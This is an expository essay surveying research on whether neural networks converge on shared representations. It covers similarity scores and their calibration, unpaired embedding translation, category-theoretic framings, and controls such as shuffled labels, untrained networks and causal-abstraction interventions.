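*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a representational universal, meaning a structure that recurs in all sufficiently capable networks. It argues that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like those shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should arrive at the same model of the world that produced them.

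Their main measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item i, the researcher finds the k nearest items in each network and calculates what share of them the two lists have in common:

score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

For example, if the three nearest items to "cat" are lion, fox and dog in one network and dog, lion and mouse in the other, "cat" contributes 2/3.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They scored each pair of models by how much a picture's neighbours in the vision model matched its caption's neighbours in the language model. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher with the vision models. The scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the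 paper leaves open whether this means poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument for convergence. Suppose a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under some conditions, its ideal vectors satisfy

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either, then P(a, b) is the same for two pictures as for their captions. The ideal vision and language networks then have the same inner products, up to a constant. After subtracting each network's average vector, a rotation or reflection turns one set of vectors into the other. This would be a map between the networks, which is more than a high similarity score, but nothing about relation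 maps follows from the argument.

Real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. They suggest that networks may therefore align only as far as their inputs contain the same information.

### Scores that rise with network size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One cause is width. Random vectors in a wide network are nearly perpendicular, so a table of their inner products has large numbers on the diagonal, where each item's vector is paired with itself, and small ones elsewhere. Two unrelated wide networks both produce such a table, so centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score that compares these tables,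 is high for them. In one case that Gröger and colleagues work out, the true CKA has the same value below 1 at every width, but the value measured on a fixed number of items approaches 1 as the width grows.

The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 12-layer networks this way gives 144 scores, and comparing two 40-layer networks gives 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be above the highest of 144.

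To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random one. They repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers, at least 200 times. They then took the score τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffles exceeded, and rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative

A score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if τ is 0.1, but only 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

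They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 pictures and captions, as in the original experiment. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models:

| Score | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Inner products of all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | The same, corrected for the diagonal | 0.65 | −0.01 |
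| Procrustes | Vectors after the best rotation or reflection | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | Sets of the 10 nearest items | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | Sets of the 100 nearest items | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence largely disappears after calibration, while the convergence of local neighbourhoods remains. Calibration removed most of the trend, but all 204 pairs still had more in common than chance would explain, even on the global scores. The Procrustes figures come from 48 pairs with a single family of vision models, so they are less certain than the others.

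The networks also did not share the distances between near neighbours. On a version of CKA that is sensitive only to very close items, most pairs of networks were no more similar than expected by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on how near they are. The four animals above match in this way, but no linear map connects their two sets of numbers.

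### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Even the shared neighbourhoods may reflect only coarse similarity. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest are the nearest 1 per cent. The closest match to a photograph of a car might be any other car, because the collection contains nothing more similar. In a collection of millions, the closest match can be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption that names the same make for a language model.

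Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this with DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, and the language model OpenLLaMA. They kept the same 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the collection in which they looked for neighbours:

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nearest | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Single nearest | 0.058 | 0.001 |

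Scores between networks of the same kind were much more stable as the collection grew to a million. For the single nearest neighbour, two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and two sizes of DINOv2 between 0.35 and 0.45. When Koepke and colleagues replaced the original captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words, scores between vision and language networks were higher but still fell as the collection grew.

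The score did not fall when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours. So vision and language models share broad groupings at every scale, but not the arrangement within them. Koepke and colleagues argue that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found after calibration also reflects only broad groupings, since it came from the nearest 1 per cent. Sharing only broad groupings would be a weak result for a theory of meaning, because even a functor that sends "robin" and "sparrow" to the same object preserves them.

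One of their own results complicates this. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and checked whether two networks put the distances between photographs in the same order. Across all photographs, the similarity between vision and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between two vision models. Within a single class, it was 77 to 85 per cent. For class averages, the similarity was 0.79 between vision and language models and 0.94 between two vision models, a ratio of 84 per cent. Relative to what two vision models share, vision and language models therefore agreed about as closely on the detail within classes as on the broad layout.

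Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the trend that Huh and colleagues reported. They fitted a line to the original models and extended it to newer, stronger ones. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58. A negative R² means the line predicted the newer models' scores worse than their average would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to text prediction, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49. The vision models in this comparison were all versions of DINOv2, so the results don't show whether the scores would keep rising if both kinds of model improved.

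Another weakness of the measure is that a low score can come partly from how pictures and captions are paired. When Koepke and colleagues gave each picture up to 11 captions, the scores fell even though the networks had not changed.

### Translation without paired data

The evidence for a shared structure is much stronger between text models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, a system that translates one embedding model's vectors into another's. It learns from two separate collections of vectors, with no information about which vectors belong to the same text. An adapter for each model and a translator common to both map the vectors into a shared space, where the two models' vectors for the same text are almost identical.

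One test translated vectors into the space of an embedding model called GTR and looked for the correct text among 8,192 candidates:

| Method | Average cosine similarity | Correct text ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| Optimal transport, which matches the two collections as wholes | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| No translation | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |

Guessing would give an average rank of about 4,096. A cosine similarity means little by itself. In the middle row it is 0.70, which looks close to 0.80, but the matches were almost never the right text.

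Because vec2vec has no pairs to learn from, it can't succeed by memorising them, as a flexible linear map can. It has to match vectors using only the shape of each collection, so the two shapes must be similar to each other and distinctive. If a collection looked the same after rotation, for instance, several translations would fit equally well.

However, the 99 per cent comes from texts in the same dataset that vec2vec trained on, and neither model works with images or sound. This result is consistent with both the high scores that Koepke and colleagues found between two language models and their low scores between language and vision. vec2vec also translates embeddings of whole texts, and nobody fitted a relation map in each space and checked that translation preserves it.

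Model stitching is an older way to test a map between networks. The researcher connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple fitted map. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can use the translated vectors. A similarity score doesn't establish this. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi successfully stitched a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Huh and colleagues also describe work in which a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough to produce good image captions. But because such maps are fitted on paired examples, part of the success may come from the fitting.

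### Items as lists of distances

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment*, use category theory explicitly. Following the Yoneda idea that an object's arrows determine it, they replace each item's vector with a list of its distances to all the items in the dataset. They call this list the Indra representation, after a net in Buddhist texts whose jewels each reflect all the others. They hypothesize that networks converge on a shared relational structure, which these lists bring out.

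The items form an enriched category, like the texts in the theory of Bradley and colleagues, but with distances in place of probabilities. The number from x to y is the distance d(x, y), and composing arrows adds their numbers. Any distance function will do if d(x, x) = 0 and a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

Lu and colleagues use the angle between two vectors as the distance. If the angle is 30° between x and y, 70° between x and z, and 50° between y and z, the lists are:

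| Item | Distance to x | Distance to y | Distance to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0° | 30° | 70° |
| y | 30° | 0° | 50° |
| z | 70° | 50° | 0° |

According to their theorems, these lists preserve the relations between items, and different items have different lists. The lists for x and y differ by 30° in the first two positions and by 20° in the third, so the largest difference, 30°, equals the original distance between x and y. The same holds for any two items, because the detour rule prevents their lists from differing by more than d(x, y) in any position, and the lists differ by exactly d(x, y) in the position for y.

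The argument assumes nothing about networks or training, so it applies equally to a network with random weights and to cities on a map. Uniqueness also requires that no two different items are at distance zero. Angles can violate this, because two vectors of different lengths can point in the same direction. More importantly, each network has its own distances, and no theorem implies that two networks' distances match, so whether they converge has to be measured.

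Lu and colleagues report two kinds of measurement. First, they classified images using DINOv2's vectors and using the lists. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was almost the same (91.97 and 91.93 per cent). After they added heavy random noise to the vectors, the lists did much better, with 58.67 per cent against 40.16. This resistance to noise is useful, but it concerns one network at a time, so it is not evidence of convergence.

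They also matched images with captions, using separate vision and language models, and scored the matches with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions together. With the vision model ViT and the language model RoBERTa, the score for the five best images per caption was 0.486 with ordinary vectors and 1.048 with the lists. CLIP's own vectors scored 1.420. The 0.486 is a very weak baseline, because an image model's coordinates have no fixed connection with a language model's, so comparing them directly amounts to guessing.

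The lists, by contrast, are comparable only because the researcher supplies the pairs, so that position 7 stands for image 7 in one list and caption 7 in the other. The formula also includes each item's distance to itself, which reveals the correct match. If two unrelated networks have random vectors, with angles of about 90° between different items, the list for image 7 is about 90° everywhere except for a zero in position 7, and so is the list for caption 7. The two lists match almost perfectly even though the networks are unrelated. These self-distances inflate the match just as the diagonal inflates CKA. Lu and colleagues report no null comparison with shuffled pairs or an untrained network. A fairer test would measure distances only to a separate set of paired items.

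Their results for speech also need explaining. When they matched recordings to texts, all six audio models had the same score for the five best texts, 0.578, although the scores with the original vectors ranged from 0.072 to 0.431. The method may have returned much the same texts whichever model processed the recording.

### Layers as arrows

Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023), in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, define a natural transformation between networks directly. They treat an architecture as a category whose objects are the layers' vector shapes and whose arrows are the types of operation between them. A setting of the weights is a functor that turns each type of operation into a specific one. Two networks a and b with the same architecture have equivalent features if there is an invertible map τ for each layer such that

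τ_{l+1}(f_b(z)) = f_a(τ_l(z))

Here z is network b's vector at layer l, and f_a and f_b are the operations that compute the next layer in each network. Translating z and then applying f_a must give the same result as applying f_b to z and then translating. The two networks in the federated averaging example, which differ only in the order of their hidden units, meet this condition if τ swaps the units back.

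Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about a single network, considering only maps τ that reorder units. The network has a natural isomorphism to itself, other than the identity, exactly when two units in the same layer always have the same activation. If the input stays in its original order, the naturality equation requires any reordering of the first layer to leave its activations unchanged, so only units with equal activations can be swapped. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. The theorem holds for any weights, trained or not.

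Another of their results would connect separately trained networks, but its proof has a gap. Researchers have found that after the hidden units of one network are reordered, averaging its weights with another's sometimes gives a network that performs about as well as both. Chen and colleagues argue that two such networks are naturally isomorphic. They assume that averaging the weights also averages the activations at every layer, which experiments support only approximately. For a linear layer with weights W_a and W_b and inputs z_a and z_b, they derive

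(W_a − W_b)(z_a − z_b) = 0

and conclude that W_a z_b = W_b z_b. This does not follow. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the weights are 2 and 3. The equation holds because the inputs are equal, and averaging the weights does average the outputs, but W_a z_b is 2 and W_b z_b is 3.

Their measurements concern duplicate units within a single network. They define feature complexity as the number of distinct units left in a layer after duplicates are merged, and estimate it by merging units with similar incoming and outgoing weights. In VGG16, an image network trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, they could remove 77 per cent of the parameters while accuracy fell only from 93.51 to 91.78 per cent. On the much harder ImageNet, they could remove only about 5 to 10 per cent from similar networks. Some of the redundancy may come from units whose weights shrank almost to zero during training, since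 any two of these count as similar. The results show that networks contain redundant units, but not that two separately trained networks are naturally isomorphic.

The arrows in this category are also steps of computation, not relations between concepts. To test relations, a researcher could use the linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues fitted, which lead from a subject's vector in a middle layer to an answer's vector in the last layer. Because the two ends are in different layers, the comparison needs two translations between the networks, M_s for subjects and M_o for answers:

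M_o(T_A(s)) = T_B(M_s(s))

The researcher would fit M_s and M_o on words that have nothing to do with the relation, then test the equation on, for example, countries and their capitals. Both routes should end near the correct capital, and much closer together than if T_B were the map for a different relation, such as a country's main language. Both networks need a map for the relation, so capitals would suit the test much better than fathers. The linear map that Rohweder and colleagues fitted for fathers rarely reproduced the model's answers.

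## Controls that separate learned structure from fitted structure

Most of the tests described so far require a researcher to fit something, such as a relation map, a combining operator or a translation between two networks. A fitted function can supply some of the structure it appears to find. The following controls catch the main errors, in the order in which a tester would apply them:

| Step | Control | Error it catches |
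|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the category, the layer, the wording and the pass mark before looking at the vectors | Choosing whichever version of the claim happens to fit |
| 2 | Limit the flexibility of the fitted maps | Maps that do the work themselves |
| 3 | Hold out combinations, along with closely related items | Memorised answers |
| 4 | Shuffle the pairs and refit | Scores that any pairing would get |
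| 5 | Run the same test on untrained networks | Structure that comes from the architecture or the text |
| 6 | Fit rival structures with equally flexible maps | A different structure that fits just as well |
| 7 | Change the vectors and check whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted | Structure that the network does not use |

The order of the controls matters because a later control can't correct an earlier mistake. If a researcher picks the layer with the best score and then shuffles the pairs only at that layer, the comparison will be biased toward the real pairs even if the vectors contain no structure.

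### Designing the test

Suppose a researcher tries five wordings of "has as mother" at each of 32 layers and reports the best result. That makes 160 tests, and we would expect about eight to pass at the usual 5 per cent significance level even if the vectors had no structure. Choosing one layer and one wording in advance avoids this problem. Otherwise, every shuffled run has to repeat the whole search, as in Gröger and colleagues' calibration of similarity scores.

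The researcher should also write down which arrows the category has and which paths are equal. Otherwise, if applying the map for "has as mother" twice does not match the map for "has as maternal grandmother", the researcher can drop the equation between the two paths and still claim to have found a functor.

The number of examples determines how much flexibility is too much. With 1,000 pairs, compressing vectors of width 4,096 to 50 dimensions generally prevents a linear map from fitting shuffled pairs perfectly. The compression should be computed from other words so that it does not adapt to the pairs being tested.

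Leaving out single items may not be enough to rule out memorisation. In the parish register, Ana and Ben have the same mother, Dora. If the siblings have similar vectors, a map fitted on Ben but not Ana can return Dora for Ana because it memorised Dora for Ben. Leaving out both children prevents this.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced an early version of the shuffling control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were concerned that probes could succeed by memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that might do well just by memorising that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb".

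To measure this, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, uses that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on the random labels. The network can't have learned them, so any success comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

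For example, a probe that scores 97 per cent on real labels and 90 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of 7 points. A simpler probe that scores 96 and 70 per cent has a selectivity of 26 points, so its success is better evidence about the network. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on parts of speech, linear and bilinear probes were more selective than multilayer perceptrons with similar accuracy.

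*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best model for the control task is therefore a pure memoriser, which would be a poor model of real grammar. The objection also applies to tests of composition. Shuffling can change the kind of task being tested, so a gap between the real and shuffled scores could have several causes.

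One remedy is to shuffle only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a vector from a model's written reasoning into another run would lead to the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in their main analysis still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. For a map from books to authors, the equivalent would be to shuffle authors only among books of the same language and century. A map that recovers only the language and century would then do no better on the real pairs than on the shuffled ones.

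### Untrained networks

Suppose a researcher tests whether relation maps compose in a trained network and finds an average error of 0.20 on unseen items. With shuffled pairs, the error averages 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The real error is two standard deviations lower. If the shuffled errors follow a bell curve, only about 2 per cent of them would be as low, so the result looks like evidence of structure.

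The researcher then runs the test on an untrained network with the same architecture and gets an error of 0.21. If shuffling gives 0.24 there too, the untrained network already has 0.03 of the trained network's 0.04 advantage over shuffled pairs, so training added little. The remaining 0.01 could be due to chance, because networks with different random weights will have somewhat different errors, so the researcher should test several of them.

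The untrained network needs its own shuffled comparison. If its error on shuffled pairs were also 0.21, the real pairs would have no advantage in the untrained network, and their whole advantage in the trained network would come from training. Guo and colleagues' untrained BERT model showed no advantage for real pairs.

Comparison with an untrained network can also expose errors that shuffling misses. In An and Du's sequence test, the whole is by definition the average of its parts, so an untrained network would pass a comparison with shuffled parts just as well as a trained one.

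*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such comparisons as hypothesis tests. Besides random weights and shuffled labels, it suggests resetting some of the network's weights, using partly trained networks, or applying a random rotation to the vectors. The choice of control depends on the claim. For example, a random rotation is useless for testing linear relation maps because refitting the maps cancels it out, while partly trained networks help identify when a structure appears.

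### Features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders show how much an untrained network can have in common with a trained one. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The directions d are the same for every text, while the numbers z depend on the text and are mostly zero. Researchers call each direction a feature and try to work out what it stands for, such as legal language or DNA sequences. Features that stand for concepts would be natural objects for a category. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes the aim of sparse autoencoders as finding a simplified version of the network that is a strict monoidal functor. "Strict monoidal" means that things placed side by side stay exactly separate, whereas in the network they overlap.

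Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a further control, they replaced each token's starting vector in the trained model with a new random vector every time the token occurred.

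To score each feature automatically, a language model read texts in which the feature was active and wrote a description of it. It then used the description to judge whether marked words in other examples activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the version with inconsistent token vectors were close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

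Much of the explanation probably lies in the text. "Paris" starts with the same vector wherever it occurs, and random layers leave it recognisable. A sparse autoencoder can then learn a feature for "Paris", and the description "the word Paris" will score well. Heap and colleagues found that features at every layer of the random models responded to only one or a few tokens, while those in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. Training therefore changed the features, but the average score didn't reflect this. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing meaningful in trained models.

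Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model as it was and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they set the directions at random and never changed them. In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These restricted versions did almost as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders:

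| Measure | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the vectors | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with movable directions can learn a good deal despite the limit of 0.8. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can meet that limit and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to its starting point. Even so, a high score on these measures is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the concepts a network learned.

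### Rival sets of features

Even features that come from training may not be the only ones that fit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025).

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder with six features might use one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two features. A larger one with nine might use one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours the nine combinations when the autoencoder has enough features to represent them.

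The small autoencoder represents "blue square" as a combination of two features, while the large one represents it as a single feature. Whether the combined concept appears to have its own object, which matters for the question of colimits, therefore depends on the autoencoder size the researcher chose.

Leask and colleagues found evidence that the features a sparse autoencoder learns from GPT-2 Small can be broken down into simpler ones. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of the first, which rewrote each direction as a combination of about four out of 2,304 simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the simpler features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time,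 against 20 per cent for guessing.

They also moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoders had missed information. No autoencoder size gave a list of features that was both complete and impossible to break down. The study covers only two language models, and the second autoencoder left about 45 per cent of the variance in the directions unexplained. Its decompositions also need their own null comparisons, because they come from the same kind of fitting.

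One control for a category-theoretic claim is to repeat the test with other reasonable sets of objects, arrows and combining rules. Healy and colleagues similarly compared their colimit model with a simpler two-number model. The alternatives should have about the same number of adjustable parameters, because otherwise the most flexible one will usually fit best.

### Interventions and causal abstraction

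A structure can pass all the earlier controls without affecting what the network does. The last control is to change the vectors and check whether the output changes as the structure predicts. Causal abstraction is the general theory of such tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing part of the network has the same effect, after translation, as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

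Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with a task that asks whether the first two of four items stand in the same relation (same or different) as the last two. For "cat, cat, dog, fox", the answer is no, because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. One algorithm computes variables B₁, for whether the first pair matches, and B₂, for whether the second does, then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are equal.

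In another input, "hen, pig, cow, cow", the second pair matches. Replacing the first input's value of B₂ with the value from this input changes the algorithm's answer for the first input to yes. If the network implements the algorithm, some part of its vector stands for B₂, and copying that part from the second run into the first should change the network's answer in the same way. Researchers call this copying an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

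In general, let τ translate the network's state into the values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate each change i to the network into a change to the algorithm. The requirement is

τ(network run with change i) = algorithm run with change ω(i)

Like the naturality equation, this means that two routes give the same result. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) makes the connection precise by showing that many definitions of causal abstraction are special cases of natural transformations. Interchange interventions can also test whether relations compose. If a network identifies Ben's grandmother by first identifying his mother, copying its representation of Carl's mother into the run about Ben should change the answer from Fay to Gwen.

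Finding the part of the vector to copy is difficult because a variable rarely has coordinates of its own. Researchers therefore transform the vector with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map. They apply φ to the vectors from both runs, copy some of the resulting coordinates from one to the other, and then apply the inverse of φ. Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's. In a network trained on the task about pairs, a rotation was enough to reveal the algorithm, although no groups of individual units matched the algorithm's variables. But φ is trained to pass the test, so the interpretation of a successful result depends crucially on how flexible φ is.

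### Any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs produce different vectors at every layer.
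- At every layer, each possible output has some vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem concerns swaps of values that arise from actual inputs, which are the swaps researchers use in practice. The second condition holds almost surely for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but real language models seem able to produce every output.

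The proof works because φ can compute the algorithm itself. Each input has its own vector, so φ can identify the input, calculate the value each of the algorithm's variables would have, and write those values into separate coordinates. After a swap, the inverse of φ can map the new combination of values to a vector that makes the network give the required answer. The network therefore needs to contain only enough information to identify the input. Andreas's lookup table, which gives a compositionality error of zero for any network, works in a similar way.

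Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried to learn such maps in practice. On the task about pairs, they used a small three-layer network. Linear maps became much less accurate in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer stored the two comparisons there. But flexible non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer, and were more than 80 per cent accurate even in networks with random weights. However, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent for an algorithm that first copies one of the items. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, so a match that exists in theory can be hard to learn.

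Their second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records the order in which the names appear. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest could do the task. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to random-weight models of every size. The theorem does not cover these models, because they can't solve the task.

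The same experiments suggest two ways to detect a map that supplies structure the network has not learned. The first is to compare the map's accuracy with the model's ability to do the task. For linear maps, the two rose roughly together, and the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. The second is to test the map on sentences with names that were not in its training sentences. The non-linear map failed this test, although it had worked on unseen sentences with familiar names, so the usual random held-out examples would not have exposed the problem.

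### Is generalisation enough?

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments, such as Hilary Putnam's, that every physical system implements every computation if the definition of implementation is loose enough. They would still say that a network implements an algorithm when only a very complicated map connects the two, because the map lets a researcher control the network. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

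In their view, a good explanation predicts unobserved cases. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing the two relations, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows pointing up or down too. An alignment map that works only for familiar items supports no such prediction. They cite research in which linear maps helped predict how models handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

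This reply gives a reason to hold out whole kinds of items, but it doesn't settle how flexible the maps should be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this a dilemma. Linear maps may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, but if the maps can be arbitrarily flexible, a match is uninformative. They know of no principled way to balance these two risks.

### Parasite features

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like a single variable. The map combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output in question with one that affects the output but is unrelated to that distinction.

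Their example is a false rule of English, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and nothing later in the network uses it. The network chooses "is" if the second coordinate is negative and "are" if it is positive. Both words are singular, so the vector for "man" could be (−1, −0.5) and the vector for "woman" could be (1, −0.5).

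The alignment map can also use the sum of the coordinates as the variable and keep their difference fixed. The sum is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". Copying the sum from "woman" into "man", while keeping the difference at −0.5, gives (0, 0.5). The second coordinate is positive, so the verb changes from "is" to "are". The false rule predicts this change, although the network never uses gender to choose the verb.

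Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but the researchers proved that rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

A second case is harder to spot because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B is more than 99 per cent accurate at adding two-digit numbers, and it might have a variable for carrying the one. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should then change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a linear map that produced such changes reliably. But when they removed the two dimensions the map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needed them to add. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average. Other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a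 missing one, so this is strong evidence against the carry variable but not proof.

It also helps to compare the proposed structure with rivals. The researchers could try using the same distinction between carrying and not carrying to change answers by amounts other than 10. If a map can make the model "carry" a 7 as easily as a 1, it is no evidence that the model carries a 1. For chains of relations, a researcher could try to fit a map that makes swapping Ben's mother change the answer to an unrelated question. If that works as well as changing the answer about his grandmother, the successful swap is no evidence that the two relations compose.

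### Passing and failing every control

If the maps for "has as mother" passed all seven controls in a language model, that would be good evidence that training had produced an approximate functor for this relation, that the functor extends to families outside the fitted examples, and that the model uses it to name grandmothers. It would not be evidence about colimits or other relations. Nor would it show that the functor is unique, because it would have been compared only with the rivals that someone thought to test. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each variable is represented.

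A model's failure is also hard to interpret, because the test may be too weak. For example, the model might store the carry non-linearly, in which case a linear map can't recover it. A researcher can check for this by running the test on artificial data with the structure built in. Korznikov and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoders, using 100-dimensional vectors made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, one of the four autoencoder designs they tried recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance in the vectors.

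## Whether the structure is found in the network or imposed by the analyst

Suppose a language model passes every control for one small functor. The category has three objects, Landmark, City and Country. One arrow goes from a landmark to its city, another from a city to its country, and their composite from a landmark to its country. A researcher has fitted a linear map for each arrow. On unseen landmarks, applying the first two maps in sequence and applying the direct map both give a result near the right country, far more often than with shuffled pairs or in an untrained network. Replacing the part of the vector that stands for Paris with the part that stands for Rome changes the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's country from France to Italy.

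One could still object that the researcher imposed the functor on the network. The researcher chose the objects, named the arrows and decided that the maps should be linear, while the network contains only numbers. Philosophers argued about versions of this objection long before language models existed.

### Three meanings of "universal"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "universal", which has three meanings in this debate:

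- A representational universal is a structure that recurs in all sufficiently capable networks. According to *An Ontology of Representations*, the intuition behind this idea is that reality has natural joints, which any sufficiently capable intelligence must eventually discover.
- A universal in Plato's sense is a single entity in which all things with a certain property share, as all beautiful things share in Beauty.
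- A universal property, such as the one that defines a colimit, picks out an object as the best solution to a problem.

Ellerman's *On Adjoint and Brain Functors* connects the last two. In this version of Plato's theory, u is a universal for a property if the things that have the property are exactly those that participate in u, and any two universals for the same property are equivalent. Sets meet these conditions if "participates in" means "is a member of". The universal for being red is then the set of all red things, which is not one of its own members.

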